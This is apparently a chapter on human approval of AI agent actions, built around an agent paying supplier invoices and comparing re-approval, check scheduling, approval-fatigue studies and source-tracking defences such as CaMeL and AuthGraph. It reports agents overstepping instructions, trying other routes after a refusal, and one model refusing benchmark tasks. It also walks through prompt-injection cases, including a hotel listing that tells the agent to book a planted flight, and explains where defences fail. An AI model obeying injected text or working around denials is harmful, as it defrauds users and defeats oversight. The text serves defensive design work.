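Some relevant facts aren't in any record that the agent would think to open. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners. One described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki, and another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". For example, a manager may have agreed by phone to withhold payment on a Northwind invoice, and the agent couldn't learn that by reading.

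An agent can learn other facts only by taking an irreversible action. Golden and colleagues compare this to the story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a man can find out what is behind a door only by opening it. In the Northwind case, the agent can't get a receipt without making the payment.

### What remains unknown in the Northwind plan

Steps 1 to 3 make five of the fourteen tool calls, and all five only read data. Running them before asking for approval resolves most of the unknown arguments.

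| Unknown in the first plan | After steps 1 to 3 |
|---|---|
| Which invoices, and how many | Three, with their IDs |
| Amounts | €1,240, €980 and €2,150 |
| Bank account | The account in the register, ending in 4471 |
| Email address for receipts | A possible address in the register, if it lists one |
| Receipts and accompanying messages | Still unknown |
| Whether each payment succeeds | Still unknown |

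The agent can now request approval for three specific payments to a specific account. If Northwind had sent the €980 invoice twice, both copies would appear in the request and the user could remove one. The IDs of the invoices to archive are known too, although each archiving step still depends on a successful payment.

The user needs to decide which email address to use. The original plan named no source for it, so any address the agent finds in the register is only a suggestion. The agent can ask the user to confirm it in the same request as the payments.

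The receipts matter less than the amounts and the account, but attaching the wrong file could reveal another supplier's prices to Northwind. The user can ask to see the emails before they go out, or approve them now on the condition that each attachment is the receipt returned by step 4.

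## Asking again when a dependent step is ready

If the agent reads first, it can settle the amounts and the account in the Northwind plan, but not the receipts. Some users will also want to approve the plan before the agent opens any invoices. In both cases the agent can ask again once it has the real values. Asking again is the most direct way to handle an unknown argument, but it interrupts the user, and people who are interrupted often stop reading what they approve.

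### How a run pauses and resumes

Suppose the user approves the original six-step plan, with the amounts and account still blank, on condition that the agent asks again before paying. The run then goes as follows:

1. The agent carries out steps 1 to 3, which only read data.
2. The software fills in the payee, account and amount for each payment.
3. Before the payment tool runs, the software pauses the run and saves its state, including the exact calls it is holding.
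4. The user sees the resolved calls, such as "Pay Northwind Paper €1,240, account ending in 4471".
5. The user approves, changes or refuses each call.
6. The software runs the approved calls as shown, and the agent continues with their results.

Agent frameworks have this procedure built in. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* documentation calls the three decisions approve, edit and reject. A fourth, respond, lets the person answer in place of the tool, which is useful when the agent is asking a question. It is unsuitable for refusing a payment, because the model receives the answer as a successful result and might then email a receipt.

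*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system that saves a snapshot of the tool name, the parameters and the records they refer to. After approval, the system resumes from that snapshot, so the parameters can't change between the approval request and the action. The agent can do other work while it waits. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the reason.

Other software repeats some work when it resumes. In LangGraph, a workflow library from LangChain, resuming restarts the current node (one unit of the workflow) from its beginning, so any code before the pause runs again. If a developer puts the register lookup and the request for approval in the same node, the agent looks up the account again after the user approves. If the second lookup returns a different account, the money could go to one the user never saw. Putting the lookup in an earlier node avoids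 this, because the payment can use the saved result.

Conditional pauses can fail in a similar way. A LangChain developer can write a test that decides which calls need approval, and LangChain runs the test again when the agent resumes. If the call no longer needs approval, the tool runs even if the user refused it. For example, a test might require approval once the day's payments exceed €2,000. If that total resets at midnight, before the agent resumes, a payment the user refused that evening would go through.

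Approval requests can also wait a long time. An expense workflow in Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* allows seven days for an answer, and in that time a colleague might pay the invoice or correct the register. A snapshot ensures that the agent pays what the user saw, but the payment may no longer be right. The software should repeat the lookups just before paying and ask again if anything has changed.

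### What the new approval adds

The new approval covers specific values, whereas the original covered the steps and their purpose. This removes most of the disagreement about what the user agreed to. The user has now seen that €1,240 will go to the account ending in 4471, so the payment matches both the procedure and what the user expects. The user can also use knowledge that isn't in any record, such as a manager's decision to withhold payment on one invoice.

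The new approval should cover only the calls shown on the screen. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to its agent software, describes an option that keeps a tool approved for the rest of the run. If a user chose it at the first Northwind payment, later payments in that run would go through without another request for approval, whatever their amount or payee.

If the user reduces the €980 payment to €900 because of a credit note, the model might treat the other €80 as still owed and send another payment. LangChain warns that large edits to a call can lead a model to run a tool several times. By default, its framework sends the model a message saying that a reviewer replaced the call on purpose and that the model should not issue the original again.

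A refusal can also be ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another way to do a task when someone denies them permission. This helps if the person objected only to the method, but feels like overreach if they objected to the action. A user who refuses a transfer for an invoice because the account looks wrong doesn't want the agent to try paying by card. The software should hold every payment for that invoice, by any tool, until the user says what to do next.

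The user's answer can't undo what the agent has already done. By the time it asks about step 4, the agent may have sent the invoices to an outside service to extract their text. The problem is worse if earlier steps had serious consequences. Suppose the plan began by cancelling Northwind's direct debit so that the company could pay by transfer instead. If the user then refuses the transfers, the invoices remain unpaid and the direct debit has been cancelled, so the user might approve doubtful transfers just to avoid that.

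A designer can reduce this pressure by putting the steps that only read information first and asking about linked actions together, before any of them runs. This isn't possible when one consequential step needs the result of another. For example, if a plan makes a payment and then sends the receipt, the user can refuse to send the receipt only after the payment has gone through.

### Where to put the checks

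A long plan may have dozens of dependent steps, and asking the user at each one takes time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats the placement of checks as a scheduling problem and aims to minimise the user's total expected time. Its checks come after a step has run, whereas re-approval comes before it runs.

In an initial study, eight people supervised agents on five tasks. They usually checked the final result. If it was wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one said that checking every step would be no better than doing the task themselves.

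The model follows this routine. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. The expected time from step i to the end of the task is:

```
T[i,j] = confirm(j)
       + P(steps i+1 to j are all correct) × V(j)
       + the sum, for each step m from i+1 to j, of
           P(the first error is at m)
           × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m-1)]
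```

The terms are:

- **confirm(j):** the time the user needs to judge whether the result after step j is right.
- **P(steps i+1 to j are all correct):** the product of those steps' success probabilities.
- **V(j):** the expected time from step j to the end with the best choice of later checks, which is the smallest T[j,k] for any later step k. It is zero once the user has confirmed the final step.
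- **P(the first error is at m):** the probability that every step after i and before m succeeds and step m fails.
- **diagnose(i+1 to m):** the time the user needs to inspect the steps one by one until reaching the error.
- **correct(m):** the time the user needs to explain the correction.
- **redo(m to j):** the time the agent needs to run steps m to j again.
- **V(m-1):** the expected time from the last correct step to the end.

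Zhou and colleagues solve this by working backwards from the final step. They leave out correct(m) when placing the checks, because the user has to correct every error no matter where the checks are.

The worked example has five steps with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Once the user has verified step 3, the agent can either run steps 4 and 5 before the next check or stop for a check after step 4.

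Both calculations need V(4), the expected time when only step 5 remains. The step fails with probability 0.15, and then costs one unit to inspect and one to redo. It may also fail again, so V(4) appears on both sides:

```
V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)) = 1.53
```

If the agent goes straight to step 5, step 4 may fail (probability 0.15), or step 4 may succeed and step 5 fail (0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275). Going straight there turns out to be the better choice, so V(3) equals T[3,5]:

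```
T[3,5] = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 2 + V(3)) + 0.1275 × (2 + 1 + V(4)) = 2.39
```

With a check after step 4, the expected time is:

```
T[3,4] = 1 + 0.85 × V(4) + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(3)) = 2.96
```

The extra check saves some inspection and rework when a step fails, but failures are so rare here that the check takes more time than it saves. More checks are worthwhile when steps are less reliable. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when each step succeeded 70% of the time or less, and only one check, at the end, when the success rate was 99%.

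Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedules with 48 participants, who supervised simulated agents doing online shopping, editing images and playing the cooking game Overcooked. The agents worked at a set speed and made preset errors early, midway or late in the task. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with checks scheduled by the model and once with a single check at the end, and had one trial without an error.

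Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's checks, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. The model's checks shortened tasks by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came midway, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

The study is good evidence against checking only at the end, at least for agents that make mistakes this often. It is weaker evidence for the exact placement of the checks, because participants didn't try any other intermediate schedule. Zhou and colleagues compared placements only in simulation, where their schedules were slightly faster than randomly placed checks.

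### When a payment cannot be reversed

The model assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step. Suppose step 4 of the five-step example pays an invoice and step 5 emails the receipt. With either schedule, the first payment has a 15% chance of being wrong, because even the earlier check comes after the money has left. The agent can pay the right account afterwards, but it can't recover the money it sent to the wrong one.

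Adding a loss for each wrong payment doesn't change which option is better in the model. If every wrong payment adds 100 units, both expected times rise by about 17.6 units, and going straight to step 5 still has the lower expected time by the same margin. The check after step 4 can't prevent the loss, though it could stop the agent from emailing a receipt for a wrong payment. To prevent the loss, the user has to see the resolved call before the payment runs.

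The model also accounts only for time spent, so it removes checks as the agent becomes more reliable. That makes sense for an agent adding items to a shopping cart, but an agent that gets 99% of payments right would still make about ten wrong payments in a thousand. Whether to ask before a payment depends on the possible loss as well as the time and effort of asking. Zhou and colleagues suggest extending the model to include factors such as money and risk, and studying mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

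Another assumption is that a check always finds the error. In the early sessions, the eight participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Two were hotel bookings in which it wasn't clear what counted as wrong. In the other three, all in Overcooked, participants saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find the first mistake. A wrong account number may be even harder to spot, since few people have memorized their suppliers' account numbers.

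### Approval fatigue

People who face many approval requests may start approving them without reading. This is a serious objection to re-approval, since agents already commonly ask for approval at run time. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that 15 of 21 deployed agent systems did so as of April 2026. They say that a single user request to a coding agent can lead to dozens of approval prompts.

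The largest body of recent data comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which reports that users of this coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These high approval rates don't necessarily mean that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe.

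A better test is whether people notice a dangerous request. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to support making automated review the default, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. That might explain the low overall rate, but it doesn't explain the fall within sessions as easily.

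Some users turn off approval prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and links 80 of them to automatic approval. Another category, with 31 reports, covers prompts that didn't tell users what they were approving. For example, a user who approves a request to run a script named setup.py authorises whatever code is in it.

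Software shouldn't stop asking for approval just because a user has approved many times in a row. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

People without a software background refuse more often in some settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 such people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40% of the time. But the actions included buying $12 travel insurance and calling the airport to confirm a flight, which are easier to understand than a shell command and less harmful than most dangerous ones.

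Yan's study also casts doubt on the idea that asking fewer questions leads to better answers. Another group first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules and approved 67% of the excessive actions it was asked about. Overall, the share of excessive actions it blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that decided on every action. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

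### Asking less often, and in groups

The number of requests in the Northwind run depends heavily on when the agent asks:

| When the agent asks | Requests |
|---|---|
| Before every tool call | 14 |
| Before every call in a dependent step | 12 |
| Before each payment and each email | 6 |
| Once for all payments and once for all emails | 2 |
| Once for all payments, with the emails approved on conditions | 1 |

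Most of the reduction comes from not asking about reading and archiving. The user doesn't need to approve archiving each invoice because it's easy to move one back. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the software uses rules to block some actions and allow low-risk ones, and asks a person about the rest. The paper classifies actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do.

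In Pan and Hou's system, only 20 of 85 tools require approval. The system also adjusts the risk level of each call, raising it by one level if nobody can undo the action and by another if the action affects more than ten records. A call needs approval if its final level is high or critical, so a tool that normally runs without approval can still need it when the agent uses it on a large batch.

Grouping reduces the number of requests further and can show the user things that are hard to see in separate requests, such as the total or a duplicate invoice. The user needs to be able to refuse one row and approve the others. LangChain's framework requires a separate decision for each call, even when it presents several together.

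Both LangChain's and OpenAI's software can collect the requests a model makes in one turn. But if the model proposes the three Northwind payments in separate turns, the user gets three requests and has paid the first invoice before seeing the second. To group the payments reliably, the software running the plan has to resolve all three before it asks about any of them.

Some evidence suggests that people look harder at larger requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. But a developer may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that people catch more dangerous actions when they review plans.

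Very large groups bring back the original problem, because someone who has to approve sixty payments at once may only look at the total. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, each check took 38% less time when checks were more frequent, because participants had only the most recent steps to consider. One solution is to group payments to accounts the company has used before and ask separately about any new account.

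An automated reviewer could handle some requests instead. In Anthropic's experiment, its reviewing model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It did less well on 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, missing 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

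This reviewer also can't check where an unknown argument came from. In an example from Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name. The reviewer blocks such a call because the user never identified that job. But to protect it from prompt injection, it doesn't receive the results of earlier tool calls, so it can't check whether the agent found a job's ID in a query or made it up. It would be equally unable to check the source of Northwind's account number, so ordinary software should still compare that number with the one in the register.

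## Approving where a value must come from

A source rule lets the user decide which record to trust without having to recognise an account number. The user approves "the account number from Northwind's entry in the supplier register" before the agent looks it up. Just before each payment, software checks that the number came from that entry.

### CaMeL: tracking sources through a program

Much recent work on source rules builds on CaMeL or uses it as a comparison. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced the system in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its two language models. The planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never what the tools return, and writes the plan as a Python program. A quarantined model reads outside text such as emails and invoices, but it has no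 tools and can only return values to the program.

A simplified program for the Northwind payments might look like this:

```
invoices = list_open_invoices("Northwind Paper")
supplier = look_up_supplier("Northwind Paper")

for item in invoices:
    invoice = read_invoice(item.id)
    amount = quarantined_model("What amount is due?", invoice)
    pay("Northwind Paper", supplier.account, amount)
```

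CaMeL's interpreter runs this program and keeps a record with every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, the record lists the value's sources and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their sources. Here, the register lookup is a source of the account, and the invoice is a source of the amount.

Before the payment tool runs, the interpreter can check these records against a policy, such as "the account must come only from the register". A program that took the account from an invoice would fail this check. Without such a policy, CaMeL still prevents injected text from adding steps, but it would let that program pay whatever account was on the invoice. CaMeLoT also analyses the program before it runs and rejects it if it could break a stated property, so a designer could catch an account taken from the wrong source before the user sees the plan.

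The check is reliable only if the records of where values came from are accurate. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL's interpreter treats an untrusted value as trusted once the program inserts it into a piece of text. If a program inserted an account number from an invoice into the line "Pay to account ...", the record of where the number came from could be lost.

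Source records can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The first two agents treated an injected instruction in the database as data. The third received it as part of its own instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The solution was to send instructions and data separately and keep the source records attached to the data.

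Another approach makes it impossible to write a program that uses the wrong source. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, a system whose agents write programs in Haskell, a language that checks what type of value each function receives. One rule in the paper is that every bibliography entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that saves an entry accepts only a special type of value, which only the DBLP lookup can create, so the agent can sort and filter entries but can't write its own.

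Across 100 tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, none of ELBA's 925 citations had the wrong authors, year or DOI (a paper's permanent identifier). An ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong. A payment tool could work the same way, accepting only an account object created by the register lookup. That would block both a thief's account number from an invoice and a number the model had mistyped.

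### AuthGraph: a rule for each important argument

CaMeL's policies have to be set up in advance, but AuthGraph, which Wang and colleagues built, writes new source rules for each request. The agent it monitors works step by step and reads tool results directly, so the agent can respond to what it finds.

A separate planning model writes the rules. It sees only the user's request and the list of tools, which Wang and colleagues call a clean context. Since no tool results reach this model, injected text can't influence the rules. The model lists the tools it expects the agent to use, in order, and gives each important argument one of four source types:

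| Source type | What the rule requires | How AuthGraph checks it | Northwind example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | The value is in the user's request | A model compares the two | Payee |
| Literal from a result | The value appears word for word in a named tool's result | Text search, then a model if the search finds nothing | Account, from the register lookup |
| Derived from a result | The agent worked out the value from a named tool's result | A model judges | Amount, from the invoice text |
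| Any | Nothing | No check | Subject line of the receipt email |

These types correspond roughly to the labels fixed, copied, derived and open in the Northwind plan. The address for the receipts was labelled open, but a designer should not give it the type "any", because the agent could then send the receipts anywhere.

AuthGraph does not check an argument if the planning model writes no rule for it. The model is instructed to write a rule for every security-critical argument of any tool that changes something, but it can miss one. Ordinary software should refuse any payment call that has no rule for the account.

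A clean context also doesn't help the planning model choose the right source. The Northwind user asked the agent to pay the open invoices and never mentioned the register. Invoices usually include bank details, so the model could reasonably name the invoice as the source of the account. The thief's number would then satisfy the rule. Nobody reviews this choice in AuthGraph, but a user approving the plan in advance can see "account: from the supplier register" and correct it if it names the wrong record.

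If a request needs replanning, the planning model marks the points where it will replan and lists the tools that the new steps may use. When the agent reaches such a point, the model reads the actual result and writes further steps and source rules. Software rejects the new plan if it includes a tool that isn't on the list.

The context is no longer clean at that stage, because injected text in the result could influence the new rules. The list of tools limits the damage, so the list for the Northwind plan should contain only read-only tools. If it included the payment tool, a false invoice might cause the planning model to add a payment and accept the account number from the invoice.

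### The flight-code example

Wang and colleagues illustrate AuthGraph with a user who asks an agent to check a conference invitation from Dr. Chen, book a flight and a hotel, and add the trip to the calendar. Under the planning model's rule for the booking tool, the flight code must appear word for word in the flight search results.

The run then goes as follows:

1. The agent reads the invitation and searches for flights. The search returns FL-456 and FL-789.
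2. It searches for hotels. An attacker has added text to one listing, telling the agent to book flight EVIL-123 and visit a web page to verify the offer.
3. The agent checks the calendar. This step isn't in the plan, but AuthGraph allows it as a harmless extra.
4. The agent tries to open the attacker's page. AuthGraph blocks the call because it has nothing to do with booking the trip.
5. The agent tries to book EVIL-123. Booking a flight is in the plan, so AuthGraph checks the source of the code. It searches the flight results, doesn't find EVIL-123 and blocks the booking.

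The code does appear in the hotel results, but the rule doesn't allow values from that source. Checking only which tools the plan uses would have missed the attack, because the user did ask for a flight.

The instructions that Wang and colleagues publish for the fallback model don't fit this account of step 5. The fallback model decides whether to accept a value when the text search finds nothing. It receives the text from the permitted source, here the flight results, and may reject the value only if it can quote an injected instruction in that text that demands the value. Under the instructions, failing to trace a value is not evidence of an attack. The injected sentence was in the hotel listing, so a model that followed these instructions exactly would have to accept EVIL-123.

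In the experiments, the text search settled enough cases to avoid about 60% of the calls to the model. The model is a useful fallback when a correct value is formatted differently, as a date might be. But account numbers don't need the model's judgment, because the software can remove the spaces from both numbers, compare them, and refuse the payment if they differ.

### Results with older and newer models

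Wang and colleagues tested AuthGraph and CaMeL with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. The percentages below are the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| Benchmark and model | Measure | No defence | AuthGraph | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Attacks succeeded | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| | Tasks completed | 79% | 76% | 53% |
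| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | Attacks succeeded | 17% | 1% | 0% |
| | Tasks completed | 73% | 69% | 48% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | Attacks succeeded | 39% | 2% | 0% |
| | Tasks completed | 53% | 51% | 0% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | Attacks succeeded | 52% | 2% | 0% |
| | Tasks completed | 50% | 37% | 0% |

The source check contributed a lot to AuthGraph's result. When Wang and colleagues removed it and kept the checks on tools, 18% of attacks on the GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo succeeded. CaMeL's failure on AgentDyn is unsurprising, since every task there requires replanning and CaMeL can't change its program after the start.

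The figures probably make AuthGraph look somewhat safer than it is. Wang and colleagues left two successful attacks out of the AgentDyn results because they considered these attacks outside the system's scope. The test attacks also didn't adapt to the defence. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences in *AutoDojo*, not including AuthGraph, and found that fixed attacks often make a defence look much stronger than it is.

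Newer models are better at resisting these standard attacks on their own. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks per model on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Without CaMeL, 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. They warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, since adaptive attackers have broken every leading model in large tests.

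Newer models also lose less performance when they have to write the whole plan in advance. In the same benchmark, CaMeL reduced GPT-4.1's task completion rate from 78% to 38%, but GPT-5.5's only from 87% to 73%. Fable 5 refused more than half of the tasks, perhaps because they looked like security tests. On the rest, its completion rate fell from 91% to 84%.

Those runs had no source policies, however, and with recent models CaMeL still completes far fewer tasks when policies are on. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova tested it on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5. Depending on the model, it completed 13 to 17 tasks without policies and 4 to 6 with them. Garby and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs without policies and 18 with them. None of these newer tests used AgentDyn, so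 they don't show whether a stronger model would help CaMeL there.

How much the policies interfere with legitimate work seems to depend on how well they fit the task. A general rule that untrusted data must never reach the payment tool would block the Northwind payments, because the amounts come from invoices. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, that can write exceptions into its plan before it reads any outside data. Each exception allows a particular untrusted value for a particular use. A rule that allows the amount to come from the invoice, but not the account, is one such exception. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with its checks on.

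Source checks can also reduce the number of approval requests. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared several agents on AgentDojo using OpenAI's o3-mini. An agent that asked before every consequential action made about 48 requests over the tasks it completed. One that asked only when an action failed a check on its data made about 32, and one that also hid untrusted data from its planning model made about 19. All three completed similar numbers of tasks. These reductions assume that an action that passes the check needs no human review. Kolluri and colleagues assume this only for protection against attacks, not for other mistakes.

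### The right source and the wrong record

A rule that names only a tool can accept the wrong record. If the agent looks up Halden Freight in the register, the permitted tool returns a genuine account, but not Northwind's. The same problem arises in one of Wang and colleagues' cases, where a user asks an agent to transfer a code repository, which requires a confirmation code sent by email. Injected text makes the agent start deleting a repository, and the agent then uses the code from the deletion email. AuthGraph blocked this because the code didn't come from the email about the transfer. Both codes came from the same tool, so the check had to distinguish the two emails.

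The rule for Northwind should therefore specify the tool, the record (the entry with Northwind's supplier number) and the field (the current account). Naming the field matters because a text search of the whole entry would also accept any old account number stored there, or any number in a supplier's email that somebody had pasted into the free-text notes.

A lookup can also return the wrong record without any attack. In tests on industrial equipment, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that when an agent couldn't find data for the exact machine or dates requested, it sometimes returned data for a similar machine or period. The requesting program then carried on as if the data matched its request. A register search for "Northwind Paper" might similarly return "Northwind Packaging" as the closest match. The software should check that the supplier number in the result matches the one in the request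 before it uses the account.

### A corrupted register

A source rule can't detect the earlier fraud, in which someone tricks a colleague into changing Northwind's account in the register. The account number still comes from the source the user approved, so AuthGraph would allow the payment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of an attacker who tampers with the flight search itself.

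CaMeL does no better, because its interpreter tracks which record a value came from but not whether the record is true. If the designer marks the register as trusted, the fraudulent account passes. If the designer marks it as untrusted and requires a trusted source, every payment fails, including legitimate ones.

A source rule therefore makes the payment as safe as the process for editing the register. That is still an improvement, since anybody can send the company an invoice but only a few employees can edit the register. The company can strengthen the rule by requiring a second employee to confirm each change of account. It can also check the account against a separate record, such as the record of Northwind's last payment, and consult the user if the two differ. This check helps only if the same mistake or fraud wouldn't change both records.

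### A value the model works out

When the quarantined model reads an amount from a scanned invoice, CaMeL can establish that the amount came from that invoice, but not that the model read it correctly. If the model reads €980 as €9,800, by mistake or because of injected text, CaMeL records the same source as it would for the correct amount.

AuthGraph uses a model to judge derived values, but that model looks only for an injected instruction and is told not to check the agent's arithmetic or logic. A simple misreading would therefore pass. Kolluri and colleagues say that source labels can't protect against a model's hallucinations or misinterpretations, so they don't regard such checks as a full replacement for human approval.

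The designer can reduce how much the model has to work out. If Northwind offers a 2% discount for early payment, the invoice system can supply the full amount and the discount rate, and ordinary code can do the calculation. The software can then check the source of both inputs. If the model still has to read the amount from a scan, the approval needs another limit besides a source rule, such as a maximum amount. ToolFence, which Zhou and Zhang describe in their survey, checks both where sensitive arguments come from and whether calls stay within a budget.

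### "Do what the email asks"

A source rule does not protect a user who says "do what the email asks", because the rule allows anything the email contains. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often when the user leaves the action open in this way than when the user names the action and leaves only its arguments open.

Planning in advance doesn't necessarily prevent this. Garby and colleagues told CaMeL to read a file and follow the file's instructions precisely. Without source policies, the planning model sometimes wrote a program with a branch for every available tool, and the file's contents determined which branches ran. The program never changed during the run, but an attacker who controlled the file could still choose what the agent did.

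AuthGraph treats such requests as outside its scope. Wang and colleagues argue that a user who tells the agent to act on a document has chosen to trust it, so any harm from a corrupted document follows from that choice. This is reasonable for "do what the email asks", but they also apply it to a narrower request: "Invite Alice to my repo. Her info is in /user/info." If injected text in the file gives an attacker's address, the agent invites the attacker. The user trusted the file to supply Alice's address but did not agree to invite anyone else whose address it might contain.

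AuthGraph can't distinguish the two invitations, because the tools and source types are identical. Roughly 40% of the AgentDyn tasks involve this kind of trust in a document, although only two attacks on them succeeded. Garby and colleagues found the same weakness in Randori. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs, both on a task that told the agent to make the payment described in a file, after the attacker had replaced the file's contents. When they removed the agent's ability to make exceptions, the check blocked the attack, but it would also have blocked a legitimate payment from the file.

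The user can deal with part of this problem by reading the email before the agent acts on it. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks. Their agent, Prudentia, can ask the user to endorse the email, then treat its contents as trusted and carry out all ten tasks instead of having to ask about each one. A single question is easier to take seriously than ten, but a careless answer also permits more. The endorsement should cover only the text the user read, not later edits or replies.

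A user can endorse an email and keep the other source rules. If the email asks the agent to pay Northwind, the user can accept it as a reason to pay and still require the account number to come from the register.

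## Approving limits on a value

A source rule can't catch a misread amount, such as €9,800 for an invoice of €980. A limit of €2,500 per payment would catch it, and the user can set that limit before the agent opens any invoices.

### The envelope as a set of permitted calls

Suppose the user approves the Northwind plan at 9:00, before the agent has read anything, on these terms:

| Part of the envelope | Northwind payments |
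|---|---|
| Fixed fields | Payee: Northwind Paper; currency: euros |
| Source rule | Account: from Northwind's entry in the register |
| Bounded field | Amount: up to €2,500 |
| Permitted list | Invoices open at 9:00, one payment per delivery |
| Count | At most four payments |
| Cumulative budget | At most €5,000 in all |
| Expiry | 17:00 today |

Software can turn these terms into a test. If the agent has already made n payments that add up to S euros, it may pay another x euros only if every line below is true:

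```
payee is Northwind Paper, and currency is EUR
account matches the account in Northwind's register entry
invoice was open at 9:00, and nobody has paid for its delivery yet
0 < x ≤ 2,500
n + 1 ≤ 4
S + x ≤ 5,000
time is before 17:00
```

The envelope is the set of all payment sequences in which every payment passes this test. It has to contain sequences, not just single calls, because the count and the remaining budget depend on what the agent has already done. The agent may pay €2,150 when it has already spent €2,220, but not when it has spent €3,200.

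### Fields that nobody mentioned

The test should also refuse any payment that uses an argument missing from the envelope. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) calls this property scope integrity. A grant covers only calls that match every argument the user approved, except for fields that the grant explicitly allows to vary within a bound. The grant also has a maximum number of uses and an expiry.

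Without this rule, the agent could exploit any field that the envelope doesn't limit. If a payment tool has an optional "repeat monthly" argument and the envelope limits only the amount and the account, the agent could turn one payment into twelve. Kodathala and colleagues built attacks of this kind. In one, a call contains two amounts, 10,000 and −10,000, so a check that adds them up gets zero. In another, the agent hides a second recipient in an email's blind-copy field.

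ASU is a defence that runs as a gateway on a separate machine, which the agent can't control. It knows which arguments each tool takes and refuses any call that includes others. It accepts only one amount per call. A user who approves a call can also tick "allow similar", and ASU builds a grant from that call. The grant can let the amount vary up to a cap and let text vary up to a set length. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses always stay as the user approved them.

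Kodathala and colleagues tested this with simulated approvers, including one who usually noticed a changed recipient. With that approver, an attack that reused an earlier approval for a new recipient succeeded every time when the approval didn't specify the call, and never against ASU. Freed text is still a weak point, and their formal proof doesn't cover it. For example, a length limit wouldn't stop an agent from putting a bank account number in an email.

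### From the approved terms to the controls

The user approves the terms, but credentials and software checks determine what the agent can actually do. Zhou and Zhang state how the two must relate:

```
α(E(M(P))) ⊆ Permitted(P)
```

The terms are:

- **P:** the approved policy, here the Northwind envelope.
- **M(P):** the credentials and checks that implement the policy.
- **E(M(P)):** all the effects that those controls allow.
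- **α:** a translation of those effects into the policy's own terms, such as payee and amount.
- **Permitted(P):** the effects that the policy allows.

The controls must allow only effects that the approved policy permits. Suppose the company gives the agent a bank credential that can send €5,000 a day to any account, and nothing else checks the account. The bank could validate the credential correctly every time and still let the agent pay a thief. This setup fails the condition even if the agent never pays a thief, because the condition applies to everything the controls allow.

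Software that refuses some legitimate payments still satisfies the condition, though the user may find the agent useless. With a cumulative budget, the effects on both sides of the condition have to be whole payment histories, because three payments of €2,500 may each look permissible but total €7,500.

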